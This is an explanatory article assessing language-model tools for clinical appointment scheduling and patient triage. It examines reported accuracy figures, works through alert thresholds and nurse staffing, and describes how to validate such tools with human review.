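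The researchers simulated 260 treatment days, three treatment machines and 1,400 new patients in 12 categories. Some patients could use only certain machines. Those treated twice a day needed at least six hours between sessions, and those having anaesthesia needed a morning slot. New patients could start only at set times and never on a Friday, and their first session took 15 minutes longer. ChatGPT 5.4 received the rules, the current calendar and the day's new patients, then returned a complete schedule without using code or a solver. A separate Python program checked the schedules against the hard rules, and the researchers inspected a random selection by hand.

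Early schedules left patients out even though machine time was available, because the prompt asked for a feasible schedule without saying that it had to include everyone. Some schedules placed a patient's second daily session after closing time, and others let one machine finish hours before the rest. The model also applied rules inconsistently when the prompt stated them only once, so the researchers repeated the important ones. They refined the prompt on about 40 simulated days that were separate from the final test, which makes the test results more credible.

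In the final test, the schedules satisfied every hard rule in all the scenarios. Between 98.6% and 98.8% of sessions fell within a preferred one-hour window for that patient's week. Asking the model to keep patients on the same machine reduced machine changes from 52.4% of consecutive sessions to 9.4%. When given ten kinds of impossible request, such as starting a new patient on a Friday, the model identified the conflict each time instead of returning an invalid schedule.

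They then compared several methods with the clinic's actual schedule for six weeks and 2,043 appointments.

| Schedule | Sessions within the one-hour window | Machine changes between sessions | Mean idle gap | Days with overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own | 86.7% | 5.6% | 466 minutes | 20% |
| Language model: consistent times | 99.9% | 52.6% | 107 minutes | 0% |
| Language model: consistent times and machines | 99.5% | 1.3% | 230 minutes | 0% |
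| Language model: as above, with fewer long gaps | 99.5% | 7.7% | 130 minutes | 0% |
| Constraint solver, balanced priorities | 97.5% | 9.3% | 379 minutes | 0% |

The comparison probably makes all the computer methods look better than they are. The researchers acknowledge that the clinic's schedulers may have been working around constraints that the study didn't capture. Their simulation also left out urgent additions, machine breakdowns and the phone calls needed to move a patient who can't come at the new time.

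Conventional optimisation software also followed every hard rule, so the study gives no reason to prefer a language model for rule-following. Zhang and colleagues did not tune that software exhaustively and don't claim to have outperformed it. They see an advantage in that a scheduler could change priorities in plain English instead of adjusting mathematical weights. But each updated schedule took about five minutes to generate, a long wait for a patient on the phone. The researchers also used ChatGPT's public web interface, where the underlying model can change, so another team might not get the same schedules from the same prompts.

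For clinical use, Zhang and colleagues propose a tool that drafts schedules without writing them into the clinic's system. Staff would describe their priorities, the model would produce a draft, and a program would check the hard rules. A therapist or scheduling coordinator would then review the draft, and any change to a real appointment would need local approval. The team would first run the tool on past schedules, then alongside live scheduling without affecting it. The study did not test the approval step. The simulation had about 90 patients a day, and at that volume a coordinator might miss one badly placed session in a draft that had already passed the program's checks.

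### What CareConnect's percentages count

CareConnect covers more of the path from message to booking. Its language model, GPT-4o, can use eight tools:

- find free slots
- book an appointment
- move an appointment
- cancel an appointment
- list the patient's appointments
- list a department's clinicians
- email a confirmation
- look up information such as parking or how to prepare for a blood test

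Hasan and colleagues tested CareConnect on 680 invented scenarios, using an invented database of 30 patients and 60 clinicians. The system completed 624 scenarios, or 91.8%. A scenario counted as complete only if it had the right sequence of tool calls, the right details and an appropriate final reply. The total includes questions about parking and requests that the system should refuse, so 91.8% isn't a booking success rate. The system did worst on changes to existing appointments, completing 115 of 130 scenarios.

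The 96.0% safety compliance score means the system complied in 144 of 150 scenarios, which are part of the 680. The 150 include emergencies such as chest pain, requests for medication advice or a diagnosis, and other subjects outside the system's scope. Each scenario counts equally, so missing six emergencies would give the same score as answering six dosage questions.

It is unclear which of these happened. Hasan and colleagues write that the system correctly identified and escalated emergencies, but they list no safety failures in their breakdown of all 56 failures. They attribute 21 to conflicting requirements, 18 to losing track of long conversations and 11 to ambiguous dates. The other six were rare cases, including malformed input and competition for the same slot. They should have described the six failed safety scenarios, because safety is the tool's main selling point.

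No patients took part in the tests behind either percentage, so the results don't show whether people would get suitable appointments, attend them or come to harm. The comparison with a human receptionist is also weak. The receptionist's 85% success rate is an estimate from industry sources. CareConnect's time of 6.6 seconds per task, compared with 180 for a call, includes only three computer responses and leaves out the time a patient would need to read and type.

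### Duke's Oncology Access Assistant

Duke's assistant is used with real patients, but it starts from a medical record instead of the patient's own words. When a newly diagnosed patient seeks an appointment, a New Patient Coordinator normally spends 10 to 15 minutes reading the chart, applying the cancer centre's scheduling rules and deciding whom the patient should see and how soon. With the assistant, the coordinator enters the patient's record number and clicks a button.

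The software retrieves the previous 18 months of clinical notes, imaging reports, pathology and laboratory results, and diagnosis codes. It also searches for notes from other health systems, because many of these patients had tests or treatment elsewhere before contacting Duke. A language model receives these records and a prompt containing the scheduling rules. After an average of 14 seconds, it returns a "schedule with" answer, which identifies the provider, and a "schedule within" answer, which gives the time frame for the first appointment. The assistant also explains both answers and cites the chart data behind them.

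The Duke Institute for Health Innovation originally planned only a patient summary indicating specialty and urgency. The finished tool takes over more of the coordinator's decision. Its rules are in the model's prompt, and Duke's description mentions no separate program that checks the result, so the check depends on the coordinator. The institute's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) places the coordinator's review in a "future state" workflow, although the tool went live for breast cancer patients on 3 March 2026. Coordinators start the tool themselves and will presumably see its answers, but it is less clear how often they open the cited documents.

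Duke estimates that the assistant saved 15.74 hours over its first 77 patients. That is exactly 12.5 minutes per manual review minus 14 seconds, multiplied by 77, so the estimate includes no time for a coordinator to check anything. Five minutes of checking per patient would reduce the saving to about 9.3 hours, which would still be worthwhile. The projected saving of $31,000 a year assumes 3,000 cases, more than twice the rate of the first three weeks.

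### Twenty-nine cases out of 30

Before launch, clinical leads on the project team worked out the correct provider, time frame and supporting reasons for 30 past cases. The assistant matched their answers on 29, which Duke reports as 97%. With so few cases, the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

The usual textbook formula for a 95% interval gives 90% to 103%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson method works better for small samples and for proportions close to 100%:

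(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 29/30, n is 30, and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The interval's centre is 0.914 and its margin is 0.080, so it runs from about 83% to 99%. At 3,000 cases a year, that would mean between about 18 and 500 wrong recommendations. The result rules out a useless tool, but 30 cases are too few to tell an excellent tool from one that is wrong for one patient in six.

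The interval accounts only for chance, and it applies to future patients only if the 30 cases resemble them. Duke doesn't say how the team selected the cases or whether it had refined the prompt on them, which would inflate the result. Members of the project also set the correct answers. A second set of cases judged by clinicians outside the team would be stronger evidence. Duke planned to extend the assistant to gastrointestinal cancers, which have different scheduling rules and will need their own test.

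In the one failed case, the chart was ambiguous about how recent the patient's imaging was, and the scheduling rules depended on that. Duke doesn't publish the wording, but a note such as "recent mammogram reviewed" could mean that either the scan or the review was recent. If a rule treats scans from the past few weeks differently from older ones, the two readings lead to different appointments. Duke also doesn't say whether the mistake affected the provider or the time frame, or whether the patient would have waited longer, so readers can't judge how serious it was.

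A fixed rule could calculate the scan's age exactly if the record held a date. Without one, the rule would have to halt until someone entered it, which is inconvenient but safe. The language model had only the notes, and its answer relied on one reading of an ambiguous sentence. A coordinator checking the citation might read that sentence the same way, especially with the model's answer already on the screen.

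One remedy would be to give the assistant a third possible answer, "imaging date unclear", and have a program require a date before accepting any recommendation that depends on one. The coordinator could then phone the referring clinic for the scan date.

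## Setting the alert threshold and staffing the review

Duke's coordinators can check every recommendation, but nurses at a busy portal may respond only to alerts. In that case, the alert threshold determines how many urgent patients the tool misses and how many nurses the service needs, so health systems should set the threshold and staffing together.

### One tool at two settings

Suppose a health system receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 (1%) are truly urgent. All figures in this example are invented. The tool initially has 96% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Staff then lower the alert threshold, which raises sensitivity to 99% and cuts specificity to 94%. A nurse spends five minutes on each alert.

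| Per day | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent requests flagged | 96 | 99 |
| Urgent requests missed | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | 198 | 594 |
| Total alerts | 294 | 693 |
| Precision | 33% | 14% |
| Nurse time | 24.5 hours | 58 hours |

The second setting finds three more urgent patients and takes about 33 more nurse-hours, or about 11 hours per extra patient. That time is worthwhile if the patient is having a heart attack. It is less clearly worthwhile if the same nurses would otherwise be phoning people with alarming test results. The choice can't be settled with statistics, because it depends on what the missed patients have and what else the nurses could do.

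Precision is low at both settings because urgent requests are rare. There are 99 non-urgent requests for every urgent one, so even a 2% error rate among them produces twice as many false alarms as there are urgent patients. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence here is the share of requests that are truly urgent. At the first setting, precision would be 72% if 5% of requests were urgent, but less than 5% if only one in 1,000 were.

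Precision falls when fewer patients are critically ill, so a figure from an emergency department won't apply to a portal. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared two chatbots on children's emergency visits. Grok 3 had 97.7% sensitivity and 37.2% precision, while ChatGPT 4o had 82.9% and 79.9%. Those figures imply that about 9% of the children were critically ill. If only 1% had been, precision would have fallen to about 6% for Grok and 30% for ChatGPT, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

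### How many false alarms one missed case is worth

Staff can make the trade-off explicit by saying how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, used this method at Cerebral, an American online mental health provider. Their tool flags messages that suggest a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence. The researchers surveyed six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, and the group settled on 20 after discussion.

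That answer implies a threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8%. If a message has probability p of being a crisis, ignoring it has an expected loss of 20p and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so flagging is better when 20p is greater than 1 − p. This holds only if the tool's scores are accurate probabilities. Cerebral's developers looked for the cutoff with the lowest total loss on their own data and used 1%.

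In the invented example, the second setting finds three more patients but adds 396 false alarms, or 132 per additional patient. A group willing to accept 20 per additional patient should keep the first setting. The group should use this figure rather than the second setting's overall rate of six false alarms per urgent patient found, which can mislead because the first setting would have found most of those patients anyway.

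### Published alert volumes

Published figures on alert burden vary enormously.

| Tool | Alerts per 1,000 messages | Precision | Urgent messages missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente Northern California (Liu and colleagues) | 76 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cerebral (Swaminathan and colleagues) | about 8 | 66% | about 0.2 |
| Medicaid messages, high-sensitivity screen | 729 | 10% | 12 |
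| Medicaid messages, any two of 13 tools | 878 | 9% | 5 |

At Kaiser, the software labeled 359,144 messages "emergent" in five months, or about 2,350 a day. If each took five minutes, as in the example, answering them would take nearly 200 nurse-hours a day. The share of that time that would go to false alarms can't be calculated without the label's precision.

The two Medicaid rows come from *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested triage tools on 2,000 text messages from patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Physicians judged 8.2% of the messages hazardous. With the any-two-of-13 rule, clinicians could skip 122 of every 1,000 messages, but five of those would be hazardous. That rate, 4.1%, is only half the rate for all messages, so clinicians might as well read everything. The researchers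 also chose the high-sensitivity cutoff using the test messages, so it could do worse on new ones. Several of the researchers work for Waymark, whose own system was among those tested, which makes such an unflattering result more credible.

Cerebral's tool, which had a narrower task, first discarded messages containing none of 275 words and phrases common in crises, then scored the rest. The published specificity of 97% appears to describe only the second step. At a prevalence of about 0.5%, it would give a precision of 15%, not 66%. Across all messages, specificity was about 99.7%. The researchers may have undercounted misses, because they included an unflagged crisis only if staff later noticed it and passed it on.

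Another measure of burden is the override rate, the share of alerts that reviewers reject. Cerebral's crisis specialists marked about a third of alerts as inappropriate. The daily share ranged from 15% to 52%, so one day's high rate is a weak reason to change a threshold. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites high override rates for medication alerts, but those alerts interrupt a prescriber who already has a plan, so the rates are a poor guide to how triage nurses will respond. A high override rate may also mean that reviewers are dismissing real emergencies.

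### How many nurses the alerts need

The number of nurses needed is the number of alerts arriving each hour divided by the number one nurse can handle in that time. Over a 12-hour day, the first setting produces 24.5 alerts an hour, and a nurse who spends five minutes on each can answer 12. Two nurses can answer only 24, so they fall behind, while three can answer 36. Breaks and unanswered calls reduce this capacity. If each nurse has only 50 minutes an hour for alerts, three can answer 30.

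It might seem efficient to keep every nurse busy, but alerts don't arrive evenly. Nurses can't save a quiet ten minutes for later, while a sudden burst creates a queue that only spare capacity can clear. For a single nurse, with random arrivals and calls of varying length, the average wait is:

wait = time per alert × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

The busy share is the fraction of the nurse's time that alerts take up. With five-minute alerts, the average wait is 5 minutes at a busy share of 50%, 20 minutes at 80%, 45 minutes at 90% and 95 minutes at 95%.

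Alerts wait less with a team than with a single nurse, because any free nurse can take the next one, but waits still rise steeply when the team is busy nearly all the time. The next table uses Erlang C, the standard formula for several nurses sharing a queue.

| Setting | Nurses | Busy share | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | over 100% | grows all day |
| First | 3 | 68% | 2.4 minutes |
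| First | 4 | 51% | 0.5 minutes |
| Second | 3 | over 100% | grows all day |
| Second | 5 | 96% | 24 minutes |
| Second | 6 | 80% | 2.2 minutes |

At the second setting, five nurses can keep up, but adding a sixth cuts the average wait from 24 minutes to about two. The formula assumes the queue has reached a steady state, so the wait with five nurses would be shorter than 24 minutes on a shift that starts with no queue and longer on one that starts with alerts left over from the night.

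Suppose managers respond to a serious missed case by switching to the second setting, but keep the three nurses they hired for the first. The second setting flags three more urgent patients a day, but nearly 58 alerts now arrive each hour and the nurses answer only 36. By the end of the day, 261 alerts are waiting, about 37 of them from truly urgent patients. If the nurses answer alerts in the order they arrive, the last patient waits more than seven hours.

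Answering the highest-scoring alerts first would help many of these patients. However, the extra patients found by lowering the threshold have the lowest scores, so they would wait longest.

Specialists can review alerts quickly when there are few of them. At Cerebral, the tool produced roughly 26 alerts a day, and specialists usually reviewed each one within a minute of its appearing. The median time from the patient's message to that review was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of that time was probably spent waiting for the software, which checked for new messages every ten minutes. Before the tool, responses took more than nine hours on average. That earlier figure is an average for all chat messages, while the later one is a median for crisis messages, but the improvement is too large to be explained by this difference alone.

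### Nights and weekends

The staffing calculation was based on every request arriving during a 12-hour day, but portals stay open all night. Hua and colleagues report that, in a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, questions about personal symptoms increased in the evening and at night. Portal requests may follow a different pattern, so a health system should check its own hourly figures before planning shifts.

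If a fifth of the alerts at the first setting came overnight, there would be about 59, including 19 from truly urgent patients. With nobody on duty, those patients would wait six hours on average just for the morning shift to start. The three day nurses would then need about three and a half hours to clear the backlog while new alerts kept arriving. One night nurse could handle all 59 with an average wait of under four minutes, but would be idle for more than half of the shift. Several clinics could share that nurse, or the nurse could do other work that is easy to interrupt.

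Patients are in no less danger at 3am, so a smaller night team is not a good reason to raise the threshold. If the service can't staff the night, the tool should show patients a plain notice that nobody will read their request before morning, and direct anyone with danger signs to an emergency number or a staffed advice line. At weekends, a nurse may answer promptly but have no clinic appointment to offer, so some patients who could have seen a doctor on a weekday would have to go to an emergency department.

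### When nobody answers an alert

Alerts can go unanswered even when there are very few. *Cancer Care Team's Management of Clinical Alerts* (Rincones, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2023) covers 877 alerts at four Australian cancer centres, where patients reported symptoms online each month. Staff were supposed to phone within two or three days of an alert. They recorded an action for only 43.7% of alerts, ranging from 25.5% at one centre to 79.3% at another.

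Some staff may have acted on alerts without recording it. The number of alerts alone can't explain the gap, because the four centres together received an average of only 31 a month. Rincones and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the difficulty of changing established clinical routines. Staff may also have learned that many alerts needed no follow-up, since 43% of those they discussed with patients required nothing further. Of the 496 actions recorded, 111 were failed attempts to contact the patient.

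A service can reduce the problem by making someone responsible for each alert and setting a time limit for responding. *The Patient Remote Intervention and Symptom Management System (PRISMS)*, a trial protocol, describes a system that monitors chemotherapy side effects and sends alerts to a dedicated mobile phone that nurses carry. They must respond to a red alert within 15 minutes and an amber one within eight hours. The system also alerts them when a patient hasn't completed a questionnaire for more than 24 hours, which may identify someone too ill to report symptoms.

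*Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* describes a different arrangement that notifies the patient and the entire care team, based partly on how hospitals communicate dangerous laboratory results. An alert is then less likely to go unseen, but each person may assume that someone else is dealing with it, so one of them still needs to be responsible.

In a portal, an unanswered alert might pass to a second nurse after five minutes and to an on-call physician after 15. Meanwhile, the patient's screen should show that no one has responded yet and when to call an ambulance. An alert should never expire and become a routine booking.

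### Separate thresholds by symptom

A single threshold treats every kind of missed case as equally bad. A group might accept 200 false alarms to avoid missing one heart attack, but only five to avoid a day's delay for a patient with a painful ear. By the earlier formula, the tool should flag possible heart attacks at a probability of about 0.5% and ear problems at about 17%.

Setting a separate threshold for each symptom is sensible in principle, but it requires enough past cases of each symptom to estimate the relevant probabilities. Rare emergencies provide too few cases, so fixed rules are safer for them. The tool also has to recognise the symptom before it can apply the right threshold. When a message mentions several symptoms, the tool should use the most cautious threshold. If the same nurses answer all the alerts, a lower threshold for headaches can lengthen the wait for patients with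 chest pain.

### Who should sign off

The people who approve the threshold should set limits on errors before they see the test results, so they are less tempted to accept whatever the tool achieved. Patwardhan (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, did this for a tool from Verily Health, with limits of 5% for undertriage of urgent cases and 30% for overtriage. In simulated cases, the tool undertriaged 6.9% of urgent cases and overtriaged 11.0% of less urgent ones, so it exceeded the first limit but stayed well below the second. A more cautious version might meet both limits, but it would need a new test.

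Signatories can't tell from percentages alone what they are approving. In the invented example, missing 5% of urgent requests would mean missing five patients a day, and false alarms on 30% of non-urgent requests would mean 2,970 alerts and almost 250 nurse-hours a day. The approval document should give these daily numbers, along with the hours of cover and the longest acceptable wait.

The threshold and the staffing should be approved by a senior clinician who is accountable for missed cases, the manager who schedules the nurses and the executive who pays for them. In England, the deploying organisation's clinical safety officer should approve them too. Patients should also have a say in how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case, although the groups that Cerebral surveyed did not include them. The supplier can show how sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold,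 but it shouldn't choose the threshold, because it doesn't employ the nurses or care for the patients. If the health system later leaves a nursing post vacant, the same people should review the threshold, because the staffing they approved is no longer in place.

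## Testing whether the recommendations are accurate

The people who approve a threshold rely on estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and a weak test can make a dangerous tool look safe. A cautious health system tests the tool on past requests, then runs it silently alongside staff before letting it affect patients. Patwardhan cites Fraser and colleagues, who argue for a similar sequence of laboratory tests, observational studies and randomised studies.

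Each stage needs a reference standard, a way to settle disagreements between clinicians, and a sample of requests. One workable plan is:

| Stage | Who sets the reference standard | How clinicians settle disagreements | Which requests they read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past requests | Clinicians outside the project team | Majority of at least three separate votes, with ties going to the more urgent rating | Requests from after the development period, with extra urgent ones |
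| Silent running | A similar panel, which sees neither the tool's answer nor the staff's | The same vote | Alerts, plus a large random sample of unflagged requests |
| Live use | The clinician who speaks to the patient, plus later medical records | Two reviewers using written definitions, and a third if they differ | Random samples of flagged and unflagged patients, followed for two weeks |

### Past requests

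Testing on past requests is inexpensive and can't hurt anyone. The clinicians should rate what the patient typed without knowing what happened next. If a patient asked only for a refill and had a heart attack that night, the request contained no warning sign for the software to detect. The health system still needs to know how often such cases occur, but it can find out only by tracking what happens to patients after their requests.

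Clinicians will disagree about many requests, and how a test handles those requests can greatly change its result. In Patwardhan's test of the Verily Health tool, the physicians disagreed on 94 of the 406 urgent cases. The tool rated 25 of those 94 too low, compared with 3 of the 312 unanimous cases. If Verily had dropped the disputed cases, it could have reported an urgent undertriage rate of 1.0% instead of 6.9%. Disputed cases belong in the test because nurses will see them every day, but it helps to report them separately.

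Separate votes are usually better than a discussion, because a senior or forceful colleague can sway the others in a discussion. Settling ties with the more urgent rating makes the test stricter on missed emergencies. It also makes overtriage look slightly rarer, because some of the tool's cautious answers then count as correct.

Developers should choose the test sample as carefully as the labels. They should test on requests from later months than the ones used to build the tool, and keep each patient's requests in only one of the two sets. Otherwise, the software may do well because the data used to build it included the same person describing the same problem. A sample of past portal requests also leaves out people who phoned about their chest pain because they didn't trust the portal with it.

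If 1% of requests were urgent, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten urgent requests, so testers usually have to add more urgent ones. This gives a better estimate of sensitivity, but it also makes the measured precision far higher than nurses will see in practice.

### Silent running

In a silent run, the software processes requests as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. Staff don't see the output because it could influence their own decisions. The run shows whether the software works with current messages and incomplete records, and how many alerts it would send at each hour of the day.

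Using the decisions staff already make as the reference standard adds no cost, but a request that staff and software both wrongly treat as routine then counts as a correct answer. A panel that settles only the disagreements never sees these shared mistakes, so it also has to read some of the requests on which the tool and the staff agreed.

Suppose a silent run covers 100,000 requests, and the tool would have flagged 3,000 of them. The panel reads all 3,000 and finds 900 urgent ones. It also reads a random 2,000 of the 97,000 unflagged requests and finds two urgent ones.

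Two missed requests in 2,000 implies about 97 among the 97,000, so the tool's estimated sensitivity is 900 out of 997, or 90%, not 900 out of 902. Because this estimate is based on only two missed requests, the total number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 350, and sensitivity could be anywhere from 99% down to 72%.

If the panel read 10,000 unflagged requests and found ten urgent ones, the estimate would still be 90%, but the range would narrow to roughly 83% to 95%. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours, which is a modest amount of time for a tool that will serve millions of people. The panel should read each request within hours of its arrival, because it may find an emergency that the staff missed, and someone would then have to phone the patient.

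### Live use

Once the tool goes live, nurses learn only about the patients it flags, so the service collects good evidence about false alarms but almost none about missed cases. To find missed cases, nurses could phone a random sample of unflagged patients the next day, and reviewers could check records for emergency visits over the following two weeks.

An emergency visit doesn't prove that the tool made a mistake, since a patient who asked about a rash on Monday may break a leg on Thursday. Two clinicians should independently judge whether the visit concerned the original problem and whether the request gave any warning of the emergency. They will miss patients who went to a hospital whose records they can't see.

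None of this shows whether patients do better than they would have without the tool. The best way to find out is to introduce it at clinics in random order and compare delays and emergency visits between clinics that have it and those that don't yet. This costs little if the health system plans it before launch, but it is impossible once every clinic is using the tool.

### The Kaiser Permanente Intelligent Navigator

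The Southern California Permanente Medical Group has published more about its tool's accuracy than most health systems have. Its study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025. The details below come from the medical group's own articles, the American Medical Association (AMA) and the trade press, not the journal paper, and these accounts sometimes conflict.

The group's earlier system, the Virtual Safety Net, looked for time-sensitive risks in what patients typed when booking their own appointments. Lubell, writing for the AMA, calls it effective but difficult to scale. However, *Safer Digital Patient Journeys*, a HealthManagement.org article, reports that the system had trouble recognising critical symptoms and matching them to the right care.

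A core team of about 15 to 20 people built the replacement over a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Kaiser Permanente is adding AI to its patient portal*. It launched in October 2024 for 4.9 million patients. One model checks the free-text box for high-risk symptoms that call for a nurse or another clinician. A second recommends a kind of care for everyone else, sometimes after follow-up questions, at most three to a screen. Patients who can't get what they need online can reach call-centre staff at any hour.

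The developers adapted language models using a relatively small number of labelled examples. Multidisciplinary teams reviewed the patient entries used for training, and physicians helped design and validate the care pathways. *Safer Digital Patient Journeys* also reports that the developers test the models on separate sets of requests, stratified by clinical scenario. The accounts don't specify how many requests those sets contain, who labelled them or how the reviewers settled disagreements.

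Physicians and operations staff continue to check the tool, from when a patient logs in until they receive care. Khang Nguyen, the lead developer, told TechTarget that this quality control, more than the technology, gave Kaiser the confidence to use the tool. He also warned against automation bias and explained why tests should be repeated. A cough, fever and sore throat once suggested flu but could now mean COVID, so a model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it.

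It is less clear which information the tested version used. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the tool already takes age and gender into account, while TechTarget describes this as a next step. The difference matters particularly for children. In Nguyen's example, a parent booking a check-up needs different options for a six-month-old and a six-year-old.

### Two sets of accuracy figures

The study covered nearly 3 million patient encounters between October 2024 and March 2025, or more than 19,000 a day. Clinicians can't have labelled that many requests, so the accuracy figures almost certainly come from the much smaller test sets. Published accounts tend to give the accuracy figures and the number of encounters in the same sentence, which makes the test seem much larger than it probably was.

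| | High-risk symptoms | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Lubell) | 96% | 81.9% |
| Precision (Lubell) | 97.5% | 85.6% |
| Recall (Lubell) | 96% | 81.9% |
| "Accuracy" (Permanente Medicine) | 97.7% | 88.9% |

Nguyen, Becker's Hospital Review and This Week Health's *Kaiser Permanente Revolutionizes Patient Care with AI Driven Navigator Platform* also give 97.7% as the accuracy for urgent cases. The most likely explanation for the difference is that 97.7% is an AUC of 0.977 converted to a percentage. The 88.9% figure for navigation may also be a converted AUC.

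If 97.7% is an AUC, it doesn't support TechTarget's claim that the tool detects an urgent case 97% of the time. That claim is about sensitivity, and a reader would reasonably conclude from it that the tool misses three of every 100 urgent patients.

Lubell's figures are probably closer to the paper's, but they also warrant caution. Her article describes the tool's "custom transformer technologies" as equipment designed for particular voltages, but a transformer in this context is a kind of language model.

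### Why recall equals accuracy

For each of the tool's two models, Lubell reports the same figure for recall as for accuracy. This would be expected if the researchers calculated recall for each class and averaged the results, weighted by class size. It would be a surprising coincidence if recall meant the share of urgent requests that the tool found.

Suppose a test set contains N requests divided into classes, such as "urgent" and "not urgent". Class k contains nₖ requests, and the tool classifies cₖ of them correctly. The recall for that class is cₖ/nₖ, and its weight in the average is its share of the test set, nₖ/N. The weighted average is therefore:

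Σ (nₖ/N) × (cₖ/nₖ) = Σ cₖ/N = total correct ÷ N = accuracy

The class sizes cancel, so the two figures are equal regardless of how many classes there are or how well the tool does on each. Verily's results are a real example.

| Physicians' rating | Cases | Tool gave the same rating | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 406 | 378 | 93.1% |
| Non-urgent follow-up | 305 | 232 | 76.1% |
| Self-care | 59 | 36 | 61.0% |
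| All | 770 | 646 | 83.9% |

The tool classified 646 of 770 cases correctly, so its accuracy is 83.9%. The weighted average of the three recalls is also 83.9%. Readers cannot tell from this figure that the tool found 93.1% of the urgent cases. Here the average understates sensitivity to urgent cases, but an average can just as easily overstate it.

Lubell gives the navigation model's F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as 82.8%. For a single class with 85.6% precision and 81.9% recall, the F1-score would be 83.7%. The difference is another clue that each measure may be an average over several classes.

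The 96% recall for high-risk symptoms may therefore also be an average rather than the tool's sensitivity to urgent requests. Two invented test sets of 1,000 requests show how much this could matter. Both produce the published accuracy of 96%, precision of 97.5% and recall of 96%.

| | If the figures describe urgent requests only | If the figures are weighted averages |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent requests in the test | 619 | 40 |
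| Urgent requests found | 594 | 35 |
| Urgent requests missed | 25 | 5 |
| False alarms | 15 | 35 |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 87.5% |
| Share of alerts that are urgent | 97.5% | 50% |

The tool misses one urgent patient in 25 in the first case and one in eight in the second, where half its alerts are also false. The second test set is only one possibility, and the true sensitivity could be higher or lower. The first is plausible too, since developers often add urgent requests to a test set. If they did so here, the 97.5% precision wouldn't apply to live requests, very few of which are urgent.

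The medical group could settle the question by publishing a table for the alert model like the one for Verily's tool. The table would need only the numbers of urgent requests found, urgent requests missed, false alarms, and non-urgent requests correctly left unflagged.

### Bookings and abandoned sessions

The study's other results describe what patients did on the site. Patients abandoned 2.94% of sessions, and the successful booking rate was 53.68% after researchers used timestamps to filter out repeated attempts.

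The rate of "successful bookings" includes patients whom the tool directed to a pharmacy, a nurse clinic or a message to a clinician, as well as those who booked appointments. That makes sense for a tool meant to avoid unnecessary visits, but Nguyen's claim that more than half of users "made timely and appropriate appointments" is too strong. Selecting an option also doesn't show that it was appropriate, since a patient with a dangerous headache who accepts a routine appointment would presumably count as a success.

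If both rates have the same denominator, about 43% of sessions ended in neither a booking nor abandonment. Some of these patients may have reached a nurse through an alert, which would be a good outcome, and others may have phoned the call centre. The accounts don't break this group down.

Nguyen compares the result with health care generally, where he says only three in ten attempts to book online succeed. The comparison would be fair only if the figure for other systems also included pharmacy visits and messages. Several accounts compare the abandonment rate with the 70% rate for online shopping carts. That is a poor benchmark for patients looking for a doctor, because people often fill a cart just to check the delivery cost.

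Becker's Hospital Review gives a more useful comparison, an earlier abandonment rate of 30%. The shorter series of questions could explain a fall from 30% to about 3%, but it isn't clear that Kaiser measured both rates the same way. At 2.94%, patients would still have abandoned about 88,000 of the 3 million sessions, and it would be worth checking whether any of those patients had typed an alarming symptom before leaving.

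Patient satisfaction rose by nearly nine percentage points, according to Lubell. The medical group distributed more than 114,000 surveys around the time of the launch, but the accounts do not include the number of replies. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of triage accuracy, because patients may be pleased with a quick appointment even when they needed an ambulance.

Lubell reports that Nguyen and his co-authors want future research to establish baseline measures before implementation, improve the tool's conversational abilities and assess clinical outcomes in real use. Without baseline and outcome data, nobody can say whether urgent patients now reach a nurse sooner than they did under the Virtual Safety Net, or whether the patients the tool missed came to harm. The tool already serves millions of people, so these measurements should have come before a comparison with online shops.

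### Language models compared with physicians

In newer studies, researchers explain more openly how they set the reference standard, but they test language models on written cases rather than in a working portal. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give the same advice when a patient describes the same problem differently. It used 6,232 scenarios based on questions from an online medical forum, messages from cancer patients and two kinds of exam case.

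For each scenario, the models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they need a test, referral or other medical resource. The researchers then used GPT-4o to rewrite cases in four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound more emphatic, or made them sound less certain.

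Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience provided the answers used for comparison. Three of them read each original case in the physician-reviewed part of the benchmark, and their majority answer became the reference standard. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

| | Accuracy on original cases | Average change after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
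| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 points |

The last column includes only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite. This is a sensible way to exclude rewrites that changed the medical facts, but it makes the physicians look more consistent than they were. Their majority answer changed in roughly 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the type of rewrite. Ordinary disagreement probably explains some of these changes, because different physicians read each version and, although a three-person vote is better than one opinion, another three people may well reach a different answer.

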